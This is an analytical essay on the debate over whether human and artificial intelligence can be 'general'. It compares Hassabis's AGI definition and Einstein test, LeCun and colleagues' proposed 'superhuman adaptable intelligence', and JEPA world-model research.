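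Goldblum and colleagues calculated that a program could choose a model for a problem by testing 100 million models on 20,000 examples, although people often take the no free lunch theorem to mean that an expert must make this choice. With a probability above 99%, the chosen model's error on new data would be within 3.4 percentage points of its error on those examples. They also combined an image network that works best on small datasets with one that works best on large ones. With a built-in preference for the simpler network, the combination did well on both sizes of dataset.

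The evidence is strong against the claim that every problem needs its own specialized learner, but it doesn't show that one learner can handle all simple problems. Goldblum and colleagues acknowledge that transformers do a limited amount of computing for each input, so they can't run many simple algorithms, and that they fail at some easy problems with a recursive structure.

### The same argument in 2017

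François Chollet, the creator of the deep-learning library Keras, made a case much like LeCun's in a November 2017 essay, *The impossibility of intelligence explosion*. He now lists it on his website with "Implausibility" in the title. Chollet wrote that there is "no such thing as 'general' intelligence", and that "we know this for a fact" from the no free lunch theorem. He argued that human intelligence is specialized in the problem of being human, just as an octopus's is in being an octopus. He doubted that a human brain in an octopus's body would survive for more than a few days.

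Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered point by point in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He quoted the computer scientist Scott Aaronson, who thought that citing the theorem to say anything useful about the limits of AI was "not a promising sign". Yudkowsky's own argument compared several ways of predicting a series of coin flips:

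- A rule that always gives heads a probability of 73% is perfect for one particular biased coin and poor for most others.
- Laplace's rule of succession gives heads a probability of (M + 1)/(M + N + 2) after M heads and N tails. It starts at 50% and gradually learns the bias of any coin.
- A person can also spot that heads, tails, tails keeps repeating, and then predict each flip almost with certainty. Laplace's rule would only settle on a one-in-three chance of heads.
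- Solomonoff induction, an ideal method that no computer can run, would eventually find any pattern that a short program can produce.

If every sequence of flips were equally likely, none of these methods would beat guessing. In a world with regularities, each of the last three does well in more environments than the one before it. A more general method also loses very little if the coin turns out to be fair. Yudkowsky concluded that human intelligence, too, is suited to a specific but very broad class of problems. People can walk on the Moon, where no human evolved, because learning from experience works there too. He also thought that people at a console could learn to steer an octopus-like robot, even if the part of the brain that controls human limbs could not.

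Yudkowsky's reply also applies to LeCun's example of the scrambled optic nerve. The visual cortex may never adapt, but engineers who knew about the scrambling device could build a second one to reverse it. LeCun is probably right about the visual cortex, but Yudkowsky is describing what people can do with all their abilities and tools.

Yudkowsky's argument makes it harder to treat "general" as an absolute term, because he could rank the methods only by assuming a world with regularities like those we observe. Chollet had said that intelligence makes sense only in relation to a specific problem, and Yudkowsky in effect agreed but made the problem much larger. Chollet later called human intelligence general in a limited sense, a description that Goldfeder and colleagues reject as a contradiction in terms.

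### Which tasks should count

In the 2019 interview, LeCun addressed the argument that the real world is full of structure. He said we think we are general because we are general over "all the things that we can apprehend". For example, we can measure a gas's pressure and temperature, but we know almost nothing about the position and motion of each molecule, and we call what we do not know heat or entropy. He thought it "very possible" that the molecules move with a strong structure that we are "just not wired to perceive".

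If he is right, we notice only the structure we evolved to notice. This would weaken the evidence from Goldblum and colleagues, because their datasets came from people, who collect data on things that make sense to them. The networks may share our blind spots. The random copies of GPT-2 had not learned from human data, but humans designed them and chose how to measure simplicity.

However, people can understand things they cannot perceive. Nobody can see X-rays or hear most bat calls, and researchers discovered both with instruments. There may still be patterns that no instrument would help us grasp, but people cannot find them unaided, since any pattern they found would be one they could grasp. LeCun's suspicion would be much more credible if an AI reliably predicted something that still looked like noise to people after years of study.

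The remaining disagreement is about the task range, the set of problems over which someone judges whether a mind is general. The answer changes with the range:

| Task range | Are humans general over it? |
|---|---|
| All yes-or-no functions of a million inputs | No, and neither is any finite machine |
| Everything computable, with unlimited time and memory | Yes, if they can take notes, but so is a home computer |
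| Problems with a structure that some learner could find | Over much of it, with gaps of unknown size |
| Tasks that people do | Yes, by definition |

LeCun's count covers all functions, and Hassabis's argument from Turing machines covers everything computable. Each choice of range determines whether humans count as general before anyone has looked at what people can do. Judging humans by the tasks that people do is circular, as Goldfeder and colleagues rightly say. Whether humans are general is a factual question if the range is problems with a structure that some learner could find. The scrambled nerve is then evidence that humans are specialized, while the invention of the 747 is evidence that they are general. Legg and Hutter's measure, which favours simple environments, comes close to such a range without starting from human abilities, though nobody can calculate it exactly.

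## How Hassabis defines AGI, and the research that follows

In his December post, Hassabis used "general" to describe what an architecture could learn in principle. His definition of AGI is much harder to meet, because it concerns what a finished system can do. In *Inside Google DeepMind's AI Strategy*, Kantrowitz's January 2026 interview from Davos, Hassabis defines AGI as a system with every cognitive ability that people have, "and I mean all".

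### The brain as the standard

Hassabis's definition of AGI includes the highest levels of human creativity. He said in the same interview that the system would have to come up with conjectures, as great scientists do, which is much harder than solving a famous one. In art, it would have to create a completely new genre, as he thinks Picasso and Mozart did, rather than a pastiche of existing work.

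In a conversation at the Indian Institute of Science (IISc) on 17 February 2026, Hassabis explained why he measures AI against people. He called the brain the only known existence proof of general intelligence, perhaps in the universe (transcript, IISc, *FIRESIDE CHAT*). That was partly why he studied neuroscience.

An existence proof shows that something is possible by giving an example. The brain shows that a physical object weighing about 1.4 kilograms can discover relativity. It doesn't show that a computer can, or that any particular design will, so Hassabis relies on his argument about Turing machines to extend the conclusion to computers. LeCun denies that the brain is an example of general intelligence, but his objection doesn't affect Hassabis's definition of AGI, because a system with every human cognitive ability would meet it even if the human range turned out to be narrow.

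The word "all" is more problematic. Kantrowitz suggested that a system that could do all those things would be superintelligent. Hassabis answered "Of course not", because individuals such as Einstein and Feynman have come up with new theories. He said this is rare but possible with the human brain architecture. He would reserve "superintelligence" for what no brain can do, such as thinking in 14 dimensions or plugging into weather satellites.

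That answer works for each ability separately but not for the combination. Einstein made discoveries in physics and Picasso founded a school of painting, but neither man did both. Most people never do either, and nobody concludes that they lack general intelligence. A single system that matched both men would have a wider range than any person who has ever lived.

Hassabis could reply that he is comparing architectures, not individuals. Both men had the same kind of brain but different upbringings, so one AI design might produce a physicist and a painter through different training. He did say the system must "potentially" be able to do such things across all domains. But he also judges current AI by what particular models fail to do, which is a standard for individuals. He has not said how many kinds of genius one system would need, so two people could accept his definition, agree about everything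 a system can do, and still disagree about whether it is AGI.

It is also unclear whether Hassabis's definition includes physical skill. At Davos, he said he would "add in physical intelligence" to the cognitive abilities, gave elite athletes as an example, and said that robotics was still far behind. When he defined AGI in India a month later, he mentioned only cognitive capabilities. A person who becomes paralysed loses no general intelligence, so it is hard to see why a system that can do theoretical physics should be denied the label AGI because it can't play tennis. If physical skill does count, AGI depends on progress in robot hands as well as in learning.

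### Legg's lower bar and DeepMind's framework

Shane Legg, now DeepMind's chief AGI scientist, has a weaker definition that avoids some of these problems. StationLM's *Google DeepMind* quotes him from the company's podcast describing what he sometimes calls "minimal AGI", which he defines as an AI agent that can do at least the sorts of mental tasks people typically can. According to the notes in Video Highlight's *The arrival of AGI*, he chose the abilities of most people as the standard because he wanted a bar that was neither too high nor too low. A system could qualify without being able to discover general relativity, since most people couldn't do that either.

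The description of the episode *The arrival of AGI* (2025) presents minimal AGI as the start of a range that ends in "full AGI". Hassabis's definition belongs near the top of that range. Legg's definition is also vague, because "typically" could cover only what most people already do or also what they could learn. For example, most people cannot speak Finnish but could have learned it as children.

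In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a framework for measuring progress towards AGI one cognitive faculty at a time. It lists ten faculties: perception, generation (producing outputs such as speech and actions), attention, learning, memory, reasoning, metacognition (knowledge of one's own thinking), executive functions, problem solving and social cognition. For each faculty, testers would give an AI system and a representative sample of adults the same range of tasks, then see where the system falls among the human scores. *google just rewrote the rules for agi*, an article about the framework, says that without a shared definition of AGI, the industry has judged progress by "vibes".

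A profile of ten faculties is more informative than a single score, because an average could hide the weakness of a system that beat 99% of adults at reasoning but only 5% at learning. The framework can help to decide whether a system meets something like Legg's standard. It is little help in judging whether one meets Hassabis's, because a representative sample of adults is unlikely to include someone like Einstein. A new theory of physics would also be hard to use as a test item, since the examiners would need to know the answer.

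### The gaps he listed

At Davos, Hassabis named several abilities that AI still lacked, and his emphasis changed during the year. The table combines the list that Kahn reported with Hassabis's later statements.

| Missing ability | January, Davos | February, India | September and October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learning from a few examples | Named | | |
| Continual learning | Named | Named | |
| Long-term memory | Named | | |
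| Long-term reasoning and planning | Named | Planning only | |
| Original ideas, such as new conjectures | Named | Named | Named |
| Consistency from task to task | | Named | Failures at "some basic tasks" |

Continual learning means learning after training has ended. A language model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and these normally stay fixed once people start using it. The model can look up a fact and use it in a conversation without changing its weights. Hassabis sees the lack of continual learning as a serious gap. He said at Davos that learning is "synonymous with intelligence" and that "general" means being able to learn in any domain.

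At an AI summit in Delhi in February, Hassabis named inconsistency as another shortcoming of current AI systems. According to Mathrubhumi, he said that they can win gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad but sometimes get elementary maths wrong, and that a true general intelligence should not have "that kind of jaggedness". People's abilities are uneven too, but a person who can solve Olympiad problems rarely gets simple sums wrong because of how they are worded.

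In October, Hassabis told The Wall Street Journal that AGI still required the full range of the brain's abilities and, most importantly, original thinking, according to *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026), an article in the Chinese technology outlet QbitAI. He regarded high scores on fixed benchmarks as improvements on narrow tasks. The article mentions none of the other gaps from January, but it says he now expected AGI sooner.

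In September, Hassabis, Legg and Manyika launched the DeepMind Institute, a platform for essays on AGI. *Google DeepMind launches the DeepMind Institute* (Constantin, 2026) reports that their launch essay defined AGI as a system with all the cognitive capabilities of the human brain. The three acknowledged that current systems still failed at some basic tasks, but wrote that "we expect those gaps to be closed soon". Legg told the Financial Times that it was too early to say AGI had arrived.

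This means that the requirement Hassabis kept repeating was also the hardest to measure. The absence of memory and continual learning from the list does not show that DeepMind had solved them.

### The Einstein test

When the moderator in India asked what capability would make him say "That's AGI!", Hassabis suggested training a system with a knowledge cut-off of "say 1911" and seeing whether it could come up with general relativity, as Einstein did. IISc's transcript mistakenly dates Einstein's theory to 1950 instead of 1915.

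In his own description of the test in February, Hassabis set the cut-off at 1911 and the target as general relativity. In 程's version, also dated to February, the cut-off is 1901 and the system has to reproduce Einstein's work of 1905: special relativity, the photoelectric effect, Brownian motion and E = mc². Hassabis himself used 1901 in a later interview, but with special relativity as the only target.

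The cut-off year changes how much the model would have to discover. By 1911 Einstein had published special relativity, the idea that gravity and acceleration have the same local effects, and a first prediction that the Sun bends starlight. Astronomers had known for half a century that Mercury's orbit did not quite fit Newton's theory, and mathematicians had worked out the geometry of curved spaces. A model with a 1911 cut-off could therefore start from Einstein's unfinished work. A 1901 cut-off would exclude all of his work on relativity, as well as the photoelectric measurements that Philipp Lenard published in 1902 and Einstein used in 1905.

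Several teams have trained models only on old texts. 张 (2026), in *AI能否实现“爱因斯坦式”的科学突破*, a summary of a feature in Nature, describes the attempt closest to Hassabis's proposal. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and tried to get it to produce quantum mechanics and both theories of relativity. He gave it descriptions of observations, such as the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of a metal, and Einstein's thought experiment about a closed lift, whose passenger cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

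The model once suggested that light breaks up into many independent pulses, which is close to the idea of light quanta. But it mostly failed, imitating the language of old physics books without relating the phenomena to one another. Even if it had succeeded with the lift, the result would have been hard to interpret, because a large part of Einstein's achievement was seeing that this situation mattered. Hla's sister model, *GPT-1905*, has a later cut-off, and its training text covers Planck's early work and Lorentz's electron theory. It is small by current standards, with 3.29 billion parameters (weights) and about 40 billion tokens of training text.

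Nick Levine, an independent computer scientist, and his colleagues trained talkie, a larger model with 13 billion parameters, on text from before 1931. According to 张, they found that old documents are often misdated and that digitization introduces other errors. Their "1930" model could sometimes answer questions about the 1950s. Such a leak would invalidate an Einstein test, because a model that produced relativity might have been trained on text about it.

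*Introducing talkie* compares models of this type with models that have the same architecture but were trained on the modern web. In one test, the models had to write short programs in Python, a language from the 1990s. Given a function that encodes a message by moving every letter five places along the alphabet, talkie wrote the matching decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus. It had to learn this from examples in the prompt, so the result is a modest start on one of the gaps in Hassabis's January list, though far short of a discovery that would change physics.

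Luo, Shinnick and colleagues (2026) took more precautions against leaks in *A Language Model from 1913*. They trained TypewriterLM, a model with 7.24 billion parameters, on 54 billion tokens filtered by date. Because training a model to follow instructions can also introduce modern knowledge, they limited its answers at that stage to vocabulary from historical documents. They then used 2,344 historical events to test what it knew and whether it kept to its cut-off. That date suits Hassabis's test well, but Luo and colleagues were studying language and history, and did not ask the model to come up with general relativity.

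All these models write poorly compared with current systems. *Chronologic* (Underwood, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) tested how well language models represent the English-speaking world between 1831 and 1930. Models trained only on historical text came first when scored on the probability they assigned to the right answer. They could not compete with commercial models when they had to write their own answers, which an Einstein test requires.

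More old text would help only up to a point. The Decoder reported that talkie's developers hoped to collect over a trillion tokens, enough to match GPT-3.5, the model behind the original ChatGPT in 2022. The most capable models of 2026 are far ahead of that, but they were trained on text that covers relativity, so the test cannot be used on them. If a historical model fails, nobody can tell whether language models are unable to invent theories or whether this one was trained on too little text.

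Hassabis could reply that Einstein read much less than TypewriterLM did. A person reading day and night at normal speed would need about 300 years to finish the model's training text. The reply is fair, because a system that is supposed to have all human abilities should be able to learn from little data. But Einstein also had eyes, hands, teachers and a brain shaped by evolution, so the comparison measures more than creativity.

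Tom Zahavy, a researcher at Google DeepMind, thinks that more text would not solve the problem. In *LLMs can't jump* (2026), he divides discovery into three kinds of reasoning. Induction finds general rules in many observations, deduction draws conclusions from premises, and abduction proposes a new explanation. Einstein had too few observations to reach general relativity by induction, and he could not deduce its axioms, because they were the premises. Zahavy thinks an LLM could plausibly do the deduction if given Einstein's assumptions, but that it is "structurally incapable" of the jump to them. He proposes world models that obey physics, in which an AI could try out situations like the one in the lift. He thinks the hard part would be turning such a simulation into formal axioms.

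An experiment by the MIT computer scientist Sendhil Mullainathan and his colleagues gives him some support. As 张 describes it, they gave an AI model of orbital mechanics many simulated planetary systems that obeyed Newton's laws. The model learned something about the orbits, but instead of finding the single law of gravity behind them, it produced different incorrect laws for different systems. Because the model was specialized, the result is only weak evidence about the largest LLMs.

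"Structurally incapable" still looks too strong. In May 2026 an AI disproved an 80-year-old conjecture of Paul Erdős. Mullainathan called the result a real conceptual advance because the AI introduced some small new abstractions, but he added that it had combined ideas already in the literature, and that this was unlike Einstein's leap. That makes the difference one of degree, and nobody has said how large a leap has to be.

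Another problem with the test, which better models would not fix, is that almost every physicist alive in 1911 would have failed it. Failing is therefore weak evidence against general intelligence. Passing would be impressive evidence of creativity in physics, but a model that discovered relativity might still be unable to paint, plan a career or learn a new job, even though Hassabis called this "a true test of whether we have a full AGI system".

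### What DeepMind builds

DeepMind's early work followed from the idea that general intelligence means general learning. Its first big success was DQN, a program that learned to play Atari games from the roughly 20,000 pixels on the screen, with no separate information about where the ball was. DQN combined deep learning, which found patterns in the pixels, with reinforcement learning, which used the score to improve its choice of moves. In the Stanford conversation that McDowell published, Hassabis recalled that for months the program lost 21–0 at Pong to the game's built-in opponent, and that he wondered whether DeepMind had started ten or twenty years too early. Then the program won its first point, and soon it was winning whole games.

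Hassabis said at Stanford that probably the only scientific surprise of the past 15 years was how well transformers learned language from the internet without acting in a real or simulated world. He suspects that language contains more information about the world than linguists thought, and that the people who rate a model's answers add a little more. This may help explain why he is less willing than LeCun to dismiss LLMs.

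By January 2026 Hassabis was sure that large foundation models would be a key component of AGI. He was undecided only about whether they would be enough on their own, and thought it more likely that AGI would also need those one or two further breakthroughs. Stellar Moments' *Hassabis on an AI Shift Bigger Than the Industrial Age* (2026) quotes him rejecting LeCun's view in a Bloomberg interview: "Transformers aren't dead ends, that's clearly wrong".

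DeepMind therefore worked on both possibilities. Hassabis said in February that about half his team supported immediate priorities, including Google's products, and half did research that might take 18 months or longer to produce results. He counted Gemini, the company's main foundation model, as part of the shortest path to AGI. DeepMind designed Gemini from the start to handle images and video as well as text, and planned to merge its separate models into one.

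Hassabis wants world models to supply long-term planning. Veo generates 10 or 20 seconds of realistic video, and Genie 3 turns a written description into a world that a user can move around in. He sees both as steps towards a system that understands how objects behave and what causes what. LeCun also wants world models for planning, but his models predict abstract representations rather than pixels.

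These systems were still very limited in early 2026. Genie 3's worlds stayed coherent for only about a minute, whereas Hassabis's example of human planning was spending four years on a degree to get a better job in ten years. He also admitted that Veo's physics was accurate enough for the human eye but not for a physicist. A model can produce a video that looks right and still make bad predictions about a robot's next move.

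For continual learning, Hassabis looked to AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess and Go by playing against itself. He did not know whether its methods would work outside games, where the rules are less clear. Google had just released Personal Intelligence, which lets Gemini draw on a user's data, and he called it "baby steps". The feature puts the data in the context window, the material a model can take into account at one time. He wanted the model itself to change with experience and store only what was important, as he says the brain does. He told Kantrowitz that this technique "has not been cracked yet".

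AlphaEvolve is one of DeepMind's attempts at discovery. An LLM proposes changes to a computer program, automatic tests score the results, and the best versions become the starting point for the next round. This can produce new algorithms, but people first have to choose the problem and decide how to score an answer. Hassabis considers asking the right question the hardest part, and AlphaEvolve does not do that.

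Hassabis also values specialized systems, such as AlphaFold, DeepMind's best-known contribution to science. He told an audience at Stanford that he would have preferred to develop AGI slowly in something like CERN, the European physics laboratory, and meanwhile use the same ideas to build more specialized tools for curing diseases. The commercial success of chatbots made that impossible. But a fixed collection of specialized systems would not meet his definition of AGI, however many tasks it covered, because it could not learn a new kind of task by itself.

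程 reports that in the autumn Hassabis handed over day-to-day management of DeepMind and, according to Google, would spend more time on AGI strategy and scientific research while still running Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug discovery company. In February he had described protecting long-term research as part of his job leading DeepMind. His successor presumably now has more say over how well that research is protected. Hassabis hopes one day to work with an AGI and leading scientists on the next theory of physics after relativity. That work would be a cleaner version of his test, since no training text could contain the answer.

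## What LeCun proposes in place of AGI, and the research that follows

Hassabis keeps AGI as the goal and measures it against the human brain, whereas LeCun wants to give up both the term and the standard. In their February 2026 paper, Goldfeder and colleagues, who include LeCun, reject six definitions of AGI and propose superhuman adaptable intelligence (SAI) instead. They argue that this goal supports the kind of research LeCun has pursued for years. But SAI is close to what Hassabis wants, and it supports LeCun's research less than they suggest.

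### The case against existing definitions

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that human intelligence is not general in any meaningful way and that an AI can be extremely useful without being general. They also argue that industry and academia do not agree on what AGI means and that the existing definitions are inadequate. They therefore want the field to aim for SAI, which they think favours self-supervised learning and world models. Few people would deny that a specialized system like AlphaFold is useful or that "AGI" has many meanings, so the paper's argument depends mostly on its criticism of the definitions and on SAI as a replacement.

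The paper sorts definitions of AGI by two criteria. The first is whether an AI must already be able to do a set of tasks or only be able to learn them. The second is which tasks count: anything at all, anything important, anything humans can do, or anything important that humans can do. The paper leaves out consciousness because no test could settle whether a machine has it.

A good definition then has to meet three criteria. It must be feasible, meaning the goal is possible at least in theory. It must be consistent, so a definition that claims generality has to describe something truly general. And it must be assessable, with a clear way to measure progress. Besides the definitions of Hassabis, Chollet, OpenAI, and Legg and Hutter, the paper covers those of Dan Hendrycks and colleagues (2025) and Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues, including Legg (2024).

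| Whose definition | What the AI must do | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legg and Hutter | Achieve goals in a wide range of environments | Not feasible | Strong ability in all computable environments would need unlimited resources |
| Morris and colleagues | Perform a wide range of tasks at human level or above | Not feasible | Finite resources cannot support direct performance on so much |
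| Chollet | Acquire skills efficiently | Not consistent | He says human intelligence is general only "in a limited sense" |
| Hendrycks and colleagues | Match a well-educated adult's versatility and proficiency | Not consistent | Human cognition is not general |
| Hassabis | Do "pretty much any cognitive task that humans can do" | Not consistent | It covers only human tasks and leaves out physical ones |
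| OpenAI | Outperform humans at most economically valuable work | Not assessable | The set of tasks to test would keep growing |

The paper's table lists OpenAI's wording twice. One entry is credited to OpenAI and judged not assessable. The other is credited to Morris and colleagues and judged inconsistent, because economically valuable work is only a subset of all tasks. The verdicts are compatible, since the table gives only one reason even where a definition fails for several. Crediting Morris and colleagues is a mistake, which may have arisen because they discuss OpenAI's definition in their own survey of the field.

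Almost no definition of AGI could pass these tests. If a definition covers everything computable, Goldfeder and colleagues call it infeasible, and if it covers anything less, they say it isn't truly general and so contradicts itself. But the contradiction exists only if "general" means "universal", and people rarely use the word that way. A general practitioner treats common illnesses and refers patients with rare ones to a specialist, yet people don't consider the job title contradictory. Chollet's phrase "in a limited sense" is a qualification of the same kind.

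Hassabis could pass the consistency test by renaming his goal "human-level cognitive AI", without changing what he is trying to build. Goldfeder and colleagues' better objection to his definition is that human abilities are a poor limit for AI. Nobody can work out a protein's shape by looking at its sequence, so a list of human tasks would leave out what AlphaFold does.

The verdict on Morris and colleagues also seems too harsh, because a wide range of tasks is still finite, and humanity as a whole already performs every human task with a finite number of finite brains. Combining all those skills in one system may be wasteful, but that doesn't make it impossible.

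### SAI by its own standards

SAI is intelligence that is "capable of adapting to exceed humans at any task humans can do" and can also adapt to useful tasks that humans cannot do. Goldfeder and colleagues measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. A system that knows nothing about plumbing could still qualify as SAI if it could learn to outdo plumbers.

This makes SAI more feasible than an AGI that has every skill at once. But it is also more demanding in one way, because the system has to exceed people, not just match them. Taken literally, that requirement is impossible to meet in tic-tac-toe, which many adults already play perfectly. Changing the requirement to "match or exceed" would solve the problem.

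The paper is also slightly inconsistent about which tasks SAI covers. The abstract describes SAI as able to learn to exceed humans at "anything important that we can do", while the formal definition says "any task". These are different positions on the paper's own axis of task range. A robot that could never learn to balance a spoon on its nose could meet the abstract's description but not the formal definition.

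Assessing adaptation speed is the bigger difficulty. Goldfeder and colleagues compare testing skills one by one to the labour of Sisyphus, and think adaptation speed avoids this problem. But testers must still choose what a system will learn before they can measure how fast it learns. They could choose a sample of tasks, but they could also sample economically valuable work, so sampling gives adaptation speed no advantage over OpenAI's definition.

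The choice of tasks can also decide the result. Suppose one system learns chess in an hour and welding in a hundred hours, and another needs ten hours for each. Which adapts faster overall depends on how much welding matters relative to chess. The word "utility" in the definition is supposed to exclude useless tasks, but Goldfeder and colleagues leave it undefined and consider its exact meaning largely separate from their argument. Measuring SAI would require defining utility first. Defining it as economic value, an option the paper mentions, would bring SAI much closer to the OpenAI definition that the paper rejects.

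The definition sets no minimum speed, either. A system that took a thousand years to learn plumbing would count as "capable of adapting". LeCun and his co-authors object that Hassabis's idea of generality ignores limits on time and memory, but SAI has no time limit and so is open to the same objection.

### Chollet's more careful measure

In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), Chollet had already defined intelligence as skill-acquisition efficiency over a range of tasks. His measure takes account of a system's priors (what it has built in), its experience of each task and how far it has to generalize from that experience. Greatly simplified, it is:

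$$\text{intelligence} \approx \text{average over tasks of } \frac{\text{difficulty of generalizing}}{\text{priors} + \text{experience}}$$

A system that has played thousands of similar card games might learn a new one in an hour, while a system that has never seen a card needs three. The experienced system has the higher adaptation speed, but Chollet's measure might favour the novice because it learned the game with much less prior experience. Someone who needs a card player tomorrow would still choose the experienced system. Adaptation speed is therefore a reasonable measure of usefulness, but a poor measure of intelligence unless testers adjust for what each system already knew.

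Goldfeder and colleagues say their definition is closest to Chollet's, but they object to his use of the word "general" and his advice to benchmark AI against people. They mention efficiency under limited resources but measure only speed, so a developer could raise a system's score by training it beforehand on tasks like those in the test. Chollet's formula is meant to prevent this, but it is hard to apply because nobody knows how to measure everything a large model has learned in training.

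A practical test can at least hold the amount of practice fixed. Artificial Analysis' *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026) describes a test in which language models control a simulated humanoid robot in ten household and industrial tasks. Each model practises a task five times and keeps only the notes and code it wrote. It then attempts the task in ten new scenes with different rooms, lighting and details. This is close to what SAI requires and shows that the idea is workable, but Artificial Analysis had to pick the ten tasks, and the models had very different prior training.

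### How far SAI differs from AGI

A system that could learn to beat people at any human task could learn physics, painting and how to ask good questions. Hassabis would find it hard to deny that such a system was AGI, particularly since he says that "general" means able to learn in any domain. The definition of SAI is also clearer than his about physical tasks, because "any task humans can do" plainly includes them.

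Unlike Hassabis's AGI, SAI does not require one system to have the whole range of human abilities at once. A system that could learn any job in a day but forgot the previous job each time would qualify as SAI but not as AGI under Hassabis's definition. His definition therefore requires a system to retain more, although SAI sets a higher standard for performance.

The paper favors specialization, which might seem to set Hassabis and LeCun further apart. Goldfeder and colleagues insist that the AI that folds proteins should not also fold laundry. They cite evidence from biology that organisms suited to many environments are rarely the best in any of them. From machine learning, they cite negative transfer, where training a network on one task makes it worse at another because the tasks compete for the same capacity. They also note that some large models send each input to a specialized subset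 of their parameters, which they take as an admission that uniform generality doesn't work.

But a model with specialized parts is still one model. The paper concedes that a single AI could match a protein specialist if it "internally recovers specialization" through such routing, so the slogan about laundry is a claim about efficient design, not about the limits of a single AI. SAI also needs a broad learner that can become any of these specialists, which is much the same thing Hassabis meant by "general" in December. LeCun's side would build many narrow products from a broad learner, and DeepMind did roughly that when it built AlphaFold.

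### From adaptation to world models

Goldfeder and colleagues argue that a system that must learn many different tasks needs broad knowledge beforehand, and that people cannot label enough data to supply it. They therefore recommend self-supervised learning, in which a system learns without human labels by predicting missing or future parts of its data. They add that a system that can plan with a world model may manage a new task with little or no practice. They want the world model to predict a compact description of the world instead of raw pixels or words.

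The link between world models and adaptation is plausible. *追逐通用人工智能，世界模型多头并进* (蒋, 2026) describes a 2024 study of a language model trained on turn-by-turn directions for New York taxis. The model could give reasonable routes but did badly when it had to make detours. A driver with a mental map can get around a closed road she has never had to avoid before, but the model apparently had no accurate map. This is evidence that a good internal model helps with new problems, though it doesn't establish that a system trained to predict words could never learn one.

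Not everyone uses "world model" in LeCun's sense. *All the world's a robot-staging ground for tech entrepreneurs building 'physical AI'* (O'Brien, 2026) reports that definitions often depend on what people hope to build, such as robots or interactive video games. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell told 蒋's source that researchers do not yet know exactly what a world model has to represent, or whether representing physical reality would produce intelligence that generalizes.

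### How JEPA works

LeCun's preferred kind of world model is the joint embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which he proposed in 2022. Suppose a system watches a video of a ball rolling past a tree. It could learn to predict every pixel of the next frame, but most of those pixels might show leaves moving in the wind, which nobody can predict in detail. LeCun thinks models that try to predict everything waste their capacity on such details. A JEPA can ignore the leaves and predict only a description of the scene that includes the ball.

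Maes, Le Lidec and colleagues (2026), in *LeWorldModel*, a paper that LeCun co-wrote, describe a small and fairly simple JEPA. Its encoder turns each video frame into an embedding, a list of 192 numbers. Its predictor takes the current embedding and an action, such as a movement of a robot arm, and predicts the embedding of the next frame. Training compares this prediction with the embedding that the encoder produces when the next frame arrives:

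$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert \hat{z}_{t+1} - z_{t+1} \rVert^2 + \lambda \, \mathrm{SIGReg}(Z)$$

- ẑ is the predicted embedding of the next frame, and z is the real one.
- The squared distance between them is the prediction error.
- SIGReg is a penalty that keeps the embeddings varied, and λ, which the team set to 0.1, controls its weight.

The penalty is meant to prevent a problem called collapse. The system produces both the prediction and the target it is compared with, so it can reach zero error without learning anything. For example, the encoder could give every frame the same 192 zeros, and the predictor could always predict 192 zeros. A model that predicts pixels cannot collapse this way, because its target is the real frame.

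Researchers have tried several remedies:

- **A slow-moving copy.** The target comes from a second encoder, whose weights are a running average of the main encoder's. Training does not adjust this copy directly. V-JEPA, LeCun's earlier system for video, uses this method. It works in practice, but researchers do not fully understand why.
- **A frozen encoder.** DINO-WM uses an encoder that had already learned from about 124 million images, and leaves it unchanged. A frozen encoder cannot collapse, but it also cannot learn features that suit the new task.
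- **Penalties for sameness.** VICReg punishes a system if its embeddings vary too little or if their numbers repeat the same information. PLDM, an earlier JEPA, combines this idea with other terms into a seven-part objective, which makes training unstable.
- **A required bell curve.** SIGReg looks at the embeddings from 1,024 random directions and checks whether they form a bell curve in each. If every embedding is the same, they form a single spike and the penalty is large.

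To plan, the system encodes a picture of the current scene and a picture of the goal. It runs random action sequences through the predictor and finds those whose final embedding is closest to the goal's. It then generates new sequences similar to the best ones and repeats the process. After carrying out the first few actions of the best plan, it encodes a new picture of the scene and plans again.

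The system has only 15 million parameters, and one graphics processor can train it in a few hours. On Push-T, a simulated task of pushing a block into position, Maes and colleagues report a success rate 18% higher than PLDM's. Their system also beat DINO-WM on that task and planned up to 48 times as fast, in under a second. DINO-WM did slightly better at moving a cube with a robot arm in a 3D simulation. PLDM and DINO-WM both did better on the simplest task, finding the way between two rooms, perhaps because representations of scenes with so little variety are hard to spread into a 192-dimensional bell curve.

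Maes and colleagues also tested whether their system had learned any physics. The system's prediction error rose sharply when an object suddenly jumped to another place, but the rise was smaller and not statistically significant when an object suddenly changed colour. This fits LeCun's idea that a JEPA should track what matters for action and ignore surface detail. But the system was tested in small simulated worlds, and its planning works only over short periods.

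Other research supports the choice to predict representations. *From Generation to Simulation*, a 2026 survey, describes a study of JEPAs in physical planning which found that it was important to include actions and to predict representations instead of pixels. Another study in the survey found that training a video model to predict, rather than to reconstruct images, makes its internal representation useful for action.

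### What a JEPA can provably recover

A low prediction error does not guarantee that a model represents the world correctly. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) examines when a JEPA recovers the real variables behind its inputs, such as an object's position and speed. It studies LeJEPA, a version that pulls together the embeddings of related views, such as two frames of a video, and keeps the overall distribution of embeddings bell-shaped.

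Suppose every hidden variable follows a bell curve, and a ball's position in one frame has a correlation of 0.9 with its position in the next. A feature that depends on the square of the position then has a correlation of only 0.81 (0.9²), and one that depends on the cube has 0.73. LeJEPA is trained to find the features that agree best between frames, so its training favors the undistorted position. Klindt and colleagues proved that the best solution copies the hidden variables exactly, apart from a possible rotation or reflection. If the score used to compare plans does not depend on that rotation or reflection, planning with the copy gives the same plan as planning with the true variables.

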